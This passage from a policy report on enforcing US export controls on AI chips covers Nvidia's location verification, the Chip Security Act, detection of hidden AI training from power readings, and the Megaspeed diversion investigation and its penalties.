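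The terms are also incomplete. Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise those who ignore it. The announced requirement does not cover American neoclouds, and it is unclear whether a phone company like Indosat would count as a neocloud. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled by the end of 2025. Even so, the requirement is a real change from an optional service because it is backed by the threat of losing future chips.

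### Trials, accuracy and cost

Developers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100, though Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites the demonstration to argue for making location checks standard. Voltgrid News, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, puts it at about 50 miles (80 km).

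Either figure is more than good enough to tell Johor from China, but not to tell one Johor data centre from another. An operator could therefore move chips from a licensed building to an unlicensed one nearby without changing the result.

Two cost estimates differ widely, though both credit the 2024 IAPS study. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts setup and maintenance at under $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at up to $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A regulator should budget for the higher figure, which is only about 7% of the price of the servers at the Johor site alone. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

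The time needed is also uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years in 2025, while Avellar and Grunewald list timing among the methods that could be ready in about a year.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of verification compulsory. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and by July it was expected to join the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill, Eastland reported. The bill still has to pass both chambers, and the White House could seek changes first.

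Lawmakers had not released the final text by 4 December, but Eastland's sources said that the Act had undergone minimal changes. The most detailed guide is the version that its sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June. It would require every covered data centre chip exported, reexported or transferred abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department could choose among:

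- periodic audits or inventories on site;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips;
- timing checks through a landmark server;
- other methods that give significant confidence.

The requirement could vary by region and company. Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require companies to report chips that fail the check. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and impose the requirement by late December. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

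In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the June text indeed does not require random audits. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring short-notice audits or combining audits with timing.

A larger gap is that the requirement would apply when a chip is exported or transferred, so it would miss most chips already abroad. Under BIS's view that a new rental can be an in-country transfer, an operator in Osaka might need to add a mechanism to its existing chips before renting them to a Chinese company. That obligation would depend on the same disputed reading of the law as the remote-access rule. The June text also tells Commerce to study mechanisms that detect illegal access, but the requirement covers only diversion.

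### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not confirm this. Its decision to require a location tool makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although large-scale use could still cause problems that a prototype did not.

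False alarms are a more practical worry. If BIS monitored 200 sites with 5,000 chips each, and 1% of the chips were offline for maintenance at any time, it would see 10,000 silent chips, far more than its officers could visit. If it investigated only sites where more than 3% stayed silent for a month, the honest sites would drop out and the Johor site, at 8%, would remain. However, an operator that sold 100 chips, or 2% of its site's total, would go undetected.

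Repair records could expose that operator. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate the Johor site would replace about 22 chips a year, so 100 permanent losses would need explaining. BIS should ask operators to account for each chip that does not respond for more than a month. The June text of the Act already allows companies reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before they have to report a failure.

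Any new communication feature could give attackers another way in, and a central record of chip locations could become a target. A timing check can limit the first risk because it needs only a random number and a signature, not a customer's data or models. The risk to the central record is harder to remove. Some customers, such as banks and government agencies, may keep their servers off the internet, and BIS would have to accept audits instead.

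The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds to fears of kill switches by claiming that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". That overstates the June text, which says that nothing in the Act may be construed to *direct* Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes for location checks. The clause removes any duty to impose these measures but does not ban them. Congress could reassure foreign buyers more effectively by prohibiting them.

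CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve or erode trust in American technology. A buyer in Malaysia may reasonably dislike a requirement that Nvidia does not impose on the buyer's American competitors. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a Malaysian hub, who worried that new rules were slowing sales to honest customers and "vilifying an entire region". But Rudometkin would gladly promise to use Nvidia's tool if that helped customers get approval. BIS could formally offer faster licences to sites that accept timing checks.

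Beijing has already treated the idea as a security threat. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese officials had questioned the safety of Nvidia's chips after discussions in the United States about adding backdoors and kill switches, which Nvidia denied adding. They were also investigating Nvidia under antitrust law and asking whether compliance with US export controls amounted to discrimination. Location checks could bring more such pressure and strengthen the case for Chinese chips. But the immediate commercial cost would be small because, according to Eastland, Nvidia has stopped selling even its licensed H200s in China. The greater risk is that other governments come to share Beijing's suspicion, which is a good reason to publish the location software's code and let them test it.

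## Check who uses the computing power and for what

Counting chips and checking their location cannot detect renting, so someone has to check which customers have access to the chips and, in some cases, what they run. The data centre's operator can best do this, but how much it can see depends on what it rents out.

### What an operator can see

Co-location operators rent out only space. Some operators rent out whole servers, which the customers then control. Others sell a managed service, in which customers submit jobs and the operator's software assigns chips to each job.

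| Evidence | Space only | Whole servers | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The tenant, but not the tenant's customers | The company that signed the lease | Every account and login |
| Payments | Rent and electricity charges | Rental fees for each server | Charges for each job |
| Network traffic | The tenant's total, if the operator supplies the connection | Volume and addresses for each server | The same, plus traffic between the servers in a job |
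| Chip-hours (one chip for one hour) | Nothing | Hours reserved, and hours used if the lease allows monitoring | Hours reserved and hours used |
| Power draw | Each rack or room | Each server | Each chip |
| Job patterns | Only what the power draw suggests | Only what power and traffic suggest | The size, start and end of every job, and the program it ran |

Even a data centre operator that rents out only space can get some indication from its electricity meters of whether tenants are training AI models or running finished ones to answer requests (inference). *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, describes training runs that keep thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, while power use for inference varies irregularly with demand. Training servers also reach their peaks together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a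 study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power supply spare, against 21% for inference.

Suppose the Singaporean company in the Johor example had told the data centre operator that it ran a chatbot for local shops. Demand for the chatbot should fall at night. If the servers stayed near full power around the clock for six weeks and sent out little data, the operator would have good reason to ask questions, though it could not identify the client in Beijing from the power readings.

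Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they now need about how customers use their capacity. Billing records are the easiest place to start because operators already have them.

### How much a customer group can use

Take a provider in Osaka with 1,000 B200s, or 36 million aggregate TPP. The table shows its records for a 30-day month.

| Customer | Headquarters of ultimate parent | Chips reserved | Chip-hours reserved | Chip-hours used |
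|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, Singapore | Shenzhen | 200, all month | 144,000 | 115,200 |
| Company B, Tokyo | Shenzhen (same parent as A) | 160, from day 16 | 57,600 | 28,800 |
| Japanese customers | Japan | 500, all month | 360,000 | 108,000 |
| Not rented | – | 300, then 140 from day 16 | 158,400 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 720,000 | 252,000 |

Companies A and B belong to one customer group, so the provider adds up their chips and multiplies the total by 36,000, the TPP of a B200. It then divides the result by the site's total TPP of 36 million to get the group's share. This share depends on which chips the provider counts.

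| Measure | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Share of the site's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most chips reserved at once | 360 | 12.96 million | 36% |
| Average reserved over the month | 280 | 10.08 million | 28% |
| Average used over the month | 200 | 7.2 million | 20% |

Only the first measure exceeds the 12 million limit, and BIS appears to use it. According to The National Law Review, the rule refers to a data centre that "is providing or will provide access to" more than the limit. Legal 500 describes the limit as TPP "made available", and Katten advises operators to track the computing power they allocate. The limit also doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips, which fits this reading. The Osaka provider should therefore get a licence before day 16, even if Company B leaves its chips idle.

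Counting reserved chips overstates how much computing the customer does, but the operator knows that number when it signs the lease. It learns how much the customer used only afterwards, when it is too late for a licence.

Customers of a managed service often pay for what they use without reserving chips. The closest equivalent to a reservation is a quota, which limits how many chips an account can use at once. A provider could set one quota for the whole Shenzhen group and have its software refuse any job that would take the group above 333 B200s. The quota would have to apply across linked sites, since jobs can move between them.

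The older control on main users may work differently. BIS describes a main user as having more than 50% of "total compute", but the same sentence refers to the data centre's "computing capacity". The Shenzhen group has only 36% of the Osaka site's capacity but did 57% of the month's work, because the Japanese customers left most of their chips idle. Capacity seems the more natural reading, but a cautious provider would calculate both figures.

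### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 exempts commercial recommender systems because, according to BIS, they do not pose the same national security threat. The definition quoted by Holland & Knight covers AI tools designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest commercial items or content for users, based on users' behaviour, their past transactions or the features of the items.

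According to Katten, a system that generates text, images, audio, video, software or other new content does not qualify for the exception. An online shop could use the exception for a program that ranks shoes, but not for one that also writes descriptions of them. Legal 500 describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering systems that incorporate generative models. On that reading, a shop might lose the exception even if it used a language model only to read product descriptions before ranking the products.

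Law firms also differ on whether the whole data centre or only a customer's access must be used exclusively for a recommender. WilmerHale describes the exception as covering data centres that provide computing power only for a recommender. The National Law Review applies it to access used only for a recommender, which would let a provider serve other customers from the same building. The second version is more practical because few large sites have a single use.

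The supplier must name the customer in an online report to BIS, but none of the report contents Katten lists are technical evidence of what the chips run. Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The preamble says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, which would make the exception temporary for them. Katten recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

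The exception belongs to section 744.24 and does not remove the other licence requirements. The five-country licence applies whatever the chips are for, so ByteDance's suppliers could not use the exception to avoid it in Malaysia. A recommendation system that took up more than half of a site in Osaka might also need a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 control.

### Confirming that a cluster runs only a recommender

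The chip model doesn't show what a chip is used for, because a B200 that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night. The most reliable check is to control the software. An independent engineer could read the video-ranking code once, and the operator could record its cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The operator's systems would then run only code that matches the hash. This works for a managed service, but not for a customer that rents whole servers and controls its own software.

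Physical measurements could help where a verifier does not trust the software. During training, a chip runs data through a model, calculates how to improve the weights and then updates them. Inference needs only the first step, so the chip draws power in a different pattern. Chips that train together pause together to exchange results, which makes their combined power rise and fall about once a second.

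Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including 20 kinds of disguised training. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of work that was not training, so a provider with 1,000 honest inference jobs a day might have about 30 to investigate. A cloud provider can trust these readings because it controls the system beneath the customer's software, but a regulator checking the provider cannot, because the provider could supply false ones.

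Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around an H200's power cables. The most effective disguise trained only a small set of added weights and hid the brief updates among ordinary inference. Their classifier caught this 48–88% of the time when it had no examples of it. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during each update raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%.

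*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a single meter on a building's power supply could detect AI training. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step, which hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods. A full day of readings still revealed 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% more computing to train an equally good model, so a customer that needed 1,000 chips would need about 1,930 to finish in the same time.

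*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that suits the recommender exception better. The verifier records the current that a chip draws while running the declared programs and later flags readings that look different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

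| Study | What it measured | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy overall, but 43–87% on the hardest disguises | The chips' owner could fake the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip, 10 million times a second | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | One chip, and each probe needs physical access |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A building's power, at least twice a second | At least 96% of undisguised training caught, with 1% false alarms | Simulated data |
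| Kimpson | Current into one chip, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second training periods flagged | Depends on honest reference recordings |

None of these results shows that the methods would work on a recommender cluster. The experiments mainly used language models, image models and software unrelated to AI. A recommender also has to be trained, often repeatedly as tastes change, so a detector that simply recognises training would flag an honest customer. The verifier could include the recommender's training in the reference recordings, but the monitor might then accept other training too. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level could completely hide one kind of concealed training. The monitor raised no alarm on the declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign of the fault.

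False alarms would also be a problem at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is too few to establish a rate. But if each of the 5,000 chips in Johor did the same, the verifier would receive about 13,600 false alarms a day. It could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would trigger alarms on hundreds of chips at once.

A single building meter is cheaper, but some innocent work also has a regular cycle, such as Kimpson and colleagues' example of running a model over a large batch of stored requests. Batteries between the chips and the meter could hide the cycle, and an operator might install them anyway to protect the grid. The verifier could then move the meter to the chips' side of the batteries. Total energy use is an even weaker check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that a power reading puts only a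 loose limit on hidden computing, unless the verifier makes further assumptions about the operator that it cannot check.

For now, BIS would do best to accept the exception only where the operator controls which programs run, and to use power readings to decide where to look more closely. It does not need to classify the work of most Chinese customers, because the 12 million limit covers both training and inference. Classification is useful, though, when a customer from an unrestricted country may be hiding a client. If that customer split a training run among several providers, each provider would have to recognise its part of the run.

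### What a verifier can confirm without seeing the work

An outside verifier could check the 12 million limit without access to customers' data or code. The operator could give the verifier its allocation records, with each customer's name replaced by an ID and the country where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered listed beside it. The verifier would recalculate the totals, then ask to see the ownership files for a few IDs chosen at random. It should also compare the records with the number of chips on site, in case the operator has left a customer out.

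Built-in readings reveal little more. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used no model weights, training data or code. The readings still show when a customer is training and for how long. A competitor might want that information, so the verifier should be independent of the chip maker and other cloud companies.

Faster measurements carry a greater risk of exposing confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips revealed a model's structure and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text from activity inside a model. Their own method worked nearly as well with only one in every 256 readings, so a verifier has little reason to collect the full signal. The probe could also analyse the current on site, send out only an alarm or an all-clear, and delete the recording.

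These methods cannot show whether a recommendation system also writes advertisements, or whose model a customer is training. To find out, someone has to look at the program, its output or the customer's contracts. An engineer acceptable to both BIS and the customer could do this inside the data centre under a confidentiality agreement, and tell BIS only whether the program matches the supplier's report.

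## Investigate a suspected transfer and penalise it

The checks described so far can show that 400 chips in Johor have stopped responding, or that a tenant's ownership traces back to Shenzhen. BIS then has to find out who moved the chips or lied about the tenant, and decide how to respond. An investigation usually starts with a lead, moves on to suppliers' records and a site visit, and may end in criminal charges. BIS can cut off the suspect's chip supply at any stage.

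Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose crated servers officials found in Malaysia, is the best-documented example. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the case while it was still open, which they rarely do. The table adds later events and press reports to that timeline.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | BIS opens an inquiry into possible diversion |
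| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visit Megaspeed and interview an executive |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department, which has taken over the case as a criminal investigation, reportedly asks BIS to pause its own work |
| 16 November 2026 | The two departments publish their timeline |
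| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |
| Early December 2026 | The criminal investigation remains open, with no charges announced |

Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says that it complies with US export controls.

### Finding a lead

The departments attribute the Megaspeed inquiry to "proactive monitoring". International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe*, drawing on The New York Times, reports that the inquiry began after Megaspeed started importing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia. Trade records are inexpensive to search and can reveal a company that has suddenly become one of a region's largest buyers.

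An analyst can then compare the power the purchased chips would need with the capacity of the buyer's data centres. Megaspeed has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). In eight-chip servers, they would draw about 170 megawatts if they were all H100s and 240 megawatts if they were all B200s. The average data centre project that Malaysia has approved needs about 200 megawatts.

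Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts from the data centre company DayOne, enough to power about 10,000 B200s, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Megaspeed had other landlords, and chips awaiting installation use no power, so a gap between this capacity and the number of chips Megaspeed bought doesn't show that any are missing. It does give BIS reason to request every lease and electricity bill.

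Visitors and employees can supply details that trade records lack. In a letter asking Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, Senator Cotton's office (2025) cited a New York Times report of near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, where the few staff rarely saw executives. Sellers can also provide tips. Staff at a Californian hardware firm became suspicious of the order from Thailand for 750 servers, described earlier, because of an odd email.

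Serial numbers can link a machine in China to its first buyer. In November 2026, a Shanghai company offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the lender's filings included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the maker as Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte traced the rack to a Malaysian customer. The Shanghai data centre has reported links to Megaspeed, but nobody has shown publicly that Megaspeed supplied the rack.

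BIS could itself search Chinese loan filings and purchase notices for serial numbers. This would find only hardware that its owners had a reason to describe, for example because they were borrowing against it.

### Following the records to the site

BIS asked Nvidia, not Megaspeed, for the first set of records. A supplier has less reason to falsify its records than a suspect, although it may have profited from the sales. The request covered indirect sales because Nvidia's invoices might list only the server builders. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns resellers that the government may therefore examine their transactions before it contacts them.

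Investigators need to compare what suppliers sold, what the buyer declared to customs and what is on site. Reporters did part of this for Megaspeed. *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, reports that trade records showed 50,000 more chips than Nvidia had counted in its reports to the US government, a difference of more than a third of Megaspeed's reported purchases. Nvidia had sent inventory checks after visits to 12 facilities owned by eight companies, but two of those companies told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had found the missing chips in other Megaspeed warehouses, but would not say how many.

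The explanation may be true, but an investigator would want to check the serial numbers in those warehouses.

BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers in June 2025. The departments have not published what they found. A records request to a supplier can alert the suspect, since the supplier may warn its customer or stop selling to it, so visiting soon afterwards gives the suspect less time to prepare. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the same month as the visit, but the timeline does not show which came first.

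The agents interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments call Megaspeed's chief executive. Cotton's letter gives that title to someone else, and Bloomberg reported that she never held it on paper. *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Singapore later barred her from returning for giving investigators inaccurate information about her role. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

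### Handing the case to prosecutors

BIS can fine a company or restrict its supply, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant broke the law wilfully. They often ask a regulator to delay action while they gather evidence, because a public penalty can prompt suspects to destroy records or leave the country.

A suspect can keep buying chips after the chip maker bans it. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The chips may have come from orders already in progress, or from server builders and distributors with their own stock. A chip maker's ban works only if it also binds the companies that resell its chips.

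Prosecutors also need conduct that was clearly illegal at the time. Internal records describe $13.3 billion of Megaspeed contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, Business Today's summary of Reuters reporting. That is nearly three times Megaspeed's reported purchases, partly because the records include deposits and loans. The entries include a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems.

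Both entries work out at about $3.4 million a system, close to the price of a 72-chip rack. If they are separate orders for such racks, Alibaba's subsidiary was seeking about 76,000 chips, with an aggregate TPP more than 200 times the new limit. But the orders were for computing power in overseas data centres, and the records do not identify the final users or show that any hardware reached China. As the dispute over the 2023 control shows, a court might decide that companies had no fair warning that such rentals needed a licence. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they could prove that someone shipped chips to China or lied to officials.

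### The government's account and its critics

The departments present the case as a success for BIS, which spotted the activity, obtained records and visited the company within about a year. Their statement doesn't mention a pause or explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List 17 months after the visit.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Commerce of suspending its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. Her letter, in the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), also accuses Commerce of resisting other departments that wanted to restrict Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the second charge, saying that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's Office had favoured a listing for months, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses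 Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access*.

In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, four former Commerce officials, speaking anonymously, described a wider problem. One said that additions to the Entity List had come to "a complete stop", and that the department's leaders did nothing after enforcement officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites with Nvidia chips. Another complained that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, insisted on approving even minor decisions.

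Bloomberg's sources described limits on the Megaspeed investigators. In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler about the case and separately sought a meeting with BIS staff, who declined. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send their requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first. Managers also told them not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix to outsiders. These limits would have made it harder to obtain records from Nvidia, which had the most information about Megaspeed's supply.

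It is much less certain that Nvidia caused any of this. When staff forwarded Teter's email, Kessler told them to continue by the book. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, a summary of The New York Times' reporting, notes that the sequence of events does not establish that Nvidia received favourable treatment or caused the transfer to the Justice Department. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". On 20 November, Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips, according to RedState.

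The criminal investigation reasonably explains some of the delay, since a listing might have alerted suspects. But Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since at least the June 2025 visit, and The New York Times made it public that October. BIS eventually listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open, so the two could proceed together. The critics' complaint about the delay is therefore well founded, though the motives they allege remain unproved.

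Nvidia's account of when and why it stopped selling to Megaspeed is also hard to follow. Jensen Huang testified on 3 December 2026 that Teter halted shipments because Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed equipment, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. The departments date the decision to June 2025. Yet in mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be, and that the US government had said Nvidia did not need to cut off Megaspeed. Teter later told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity, but that publicity began only in October 2025.

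A customer's refusal to open its boxes is a red flag that BIS needs to hear about at once. Jensen Huang could not tell senators when Nvidia had informed Commerce. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*, he accepted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Lawmakers plan to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December.

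### Adding a company to the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, with the Treasury taking part where appropriate. The committee adds companies by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025). Under the EAR, the committee can add a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It does not need proof of an offence.

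If Bessent's account is right and the Treasury had a vote, three of the five members supported listing Megaspeed, which would have been enough to overrule Commerce. No public record shows that the committee voted before November 2026. The EAR require a vote within 30 days unless all members agree to postpone it, but the period starts when the chair circulates the proposal. A chair who opposes a listing can therefore delay it. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, has proposed a bill that would force a decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

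BIS had added nobody to the list since early October 2025, a gap of more than 13 months. CBS News reported that the last gap of a year or more was in 2008. The trade truce with China, which also led BIS to suspend the Affiliates Rule, may explain why BIS listed no Chinese companies. It's a weaker explanation for why BIS didn't list Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore.

BIS filed the listing on 23 November and published it in the Federal Register on 25 November. It named Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Swiftdata, PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed (Thailand) and Apex, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. Shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive. Alibaba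 called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips. Most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan, and BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to more goods made abroad with American technology. BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* supports BIS's reply, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide. Leaving out Footnote 4 may still let Megaspeed buy foreign-made networking equipment and less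 powerful GPUs.

Megaspeed already needed a licence for new chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under the rule that took effect four days before its listing. Because of the listing, BIS presumes it will refuse those applications instead of considering them, and the listing also applies to Megaspeed in countries such as Japan. But the listing came after most of the reported purchases, and the law does not require Megaspeed to give up the chips it already holds.

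### What each penalty can do

Penalties differ in how quickly they take effect and how much proof they need. Most of them affect only future purchases.

| Penalty | Speed | Proof needed | Effect on installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier cut-off | Days or weeks | None, since the supplier can act on its own doubts | None, unless the supplier also ends repairs and support |
| Loss of future chips, through an "is informed" letter or a refused licence | Days for a letter, often months for a licence | An unacceptable risk of diversion, for a letter | None, but the operator cannot expand or easily replace them |
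| Entity List | Weeks if the agencies agree, but 17 months after the site visit for Megaspeed | Reasonable cause to believe there is a significant risk | The owner can keep using them, but landlords may refuse to house them |
| Fine | Usually years | More likely than not that a breach occurred | None, unless a settlement adds conditions |
| Prosecution | Years | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | A court can order forfeiture, but needs the host country's help to seize chips abroad |

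BIS can also act quickly by issuing a temporary denial order, a renewable order that bars a company from dealing in goods under the EAR for up to 180 days. It can do so without hearing the company first if this is necessary to prevent an imminent breach. The order can also stop other companies from servicing the equipment, so it affects chips that are already running. BIS apparently did not use this measure against Megaspeed. According to Yeni Safak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*, Cantwell's letter cites reports that nobody imposed interim export bans on the company when its case moved to the Justice Department.

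Data centre operators have done more than the listing itself to disrupt Megaspeed's use of its existing chips. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise operators not to provide space or services to the seven companies, and DayOne told lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix. Eviction stops a suspect from renting out its servers, but they are easier to smuggle once they are in trucks and warehouses. BIS and the host government should record every serial number before the servers leave and check them again when they arrive. If Speedmatrix instead sells the servers to another Malaysian company, the sale will need a five-country licence.

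Fines are more useful against established companies than against smugglers. For each breach, BIS can impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction or $300,000 adjusted for inflation, whichever is greater. Suppose a smuggler buys 50 B300 servers at $600,000 each and sells them in China for $2.8 million each, the prices reported earlier. The profit is $110 million before other costs, and the maximum fine is $280 million if BIS uses the Chinese price. If a quarter of diversion is detected, as Epoch AI assumed, the average fine per scheme would be at most $70 million, so smuggling would still be profitable. To remove the profit, BIS would need to catch about 39% of such schemes and collect every fine in full. A shell company would probably have no money left to pay.

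Commerce reports an eighteen-fold increase in export control fines compared with the Biden administration, but the joint statement gives no amounts. The comparison is unlikely to be between total fines. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, so eighteen times the Biden administration's total would be at least $5.4 billion. The eighteen-fold figure may refer to an average or to a shorter period.

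Prosecution can send the people behind a shell company to prison even if the company has no assets. The departments count 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations since the Trump administration took office in January 2025. US prosecutors cannot reach many of the people who resell chips inside China, because selling there is legal and China does not extradite its citizens. Prosecution is also slow. In the Supermicro case, the first trial will start nearly two years after the main alleged shipments.

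BIS should overlap its penalties, because no single one is both quick and able to reach chips already in place. After a customer refuses to open its boxes, BIS could send letters to Nvidia and the server builders within days, requiring a licence for further sales to that customer. It could also issue a denial order if it has grounds to expect an imminent shipment to China. Prosecutors could then take the years they need without the suspect adding to its stock of chips.

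## Staff the work at home and in host countries

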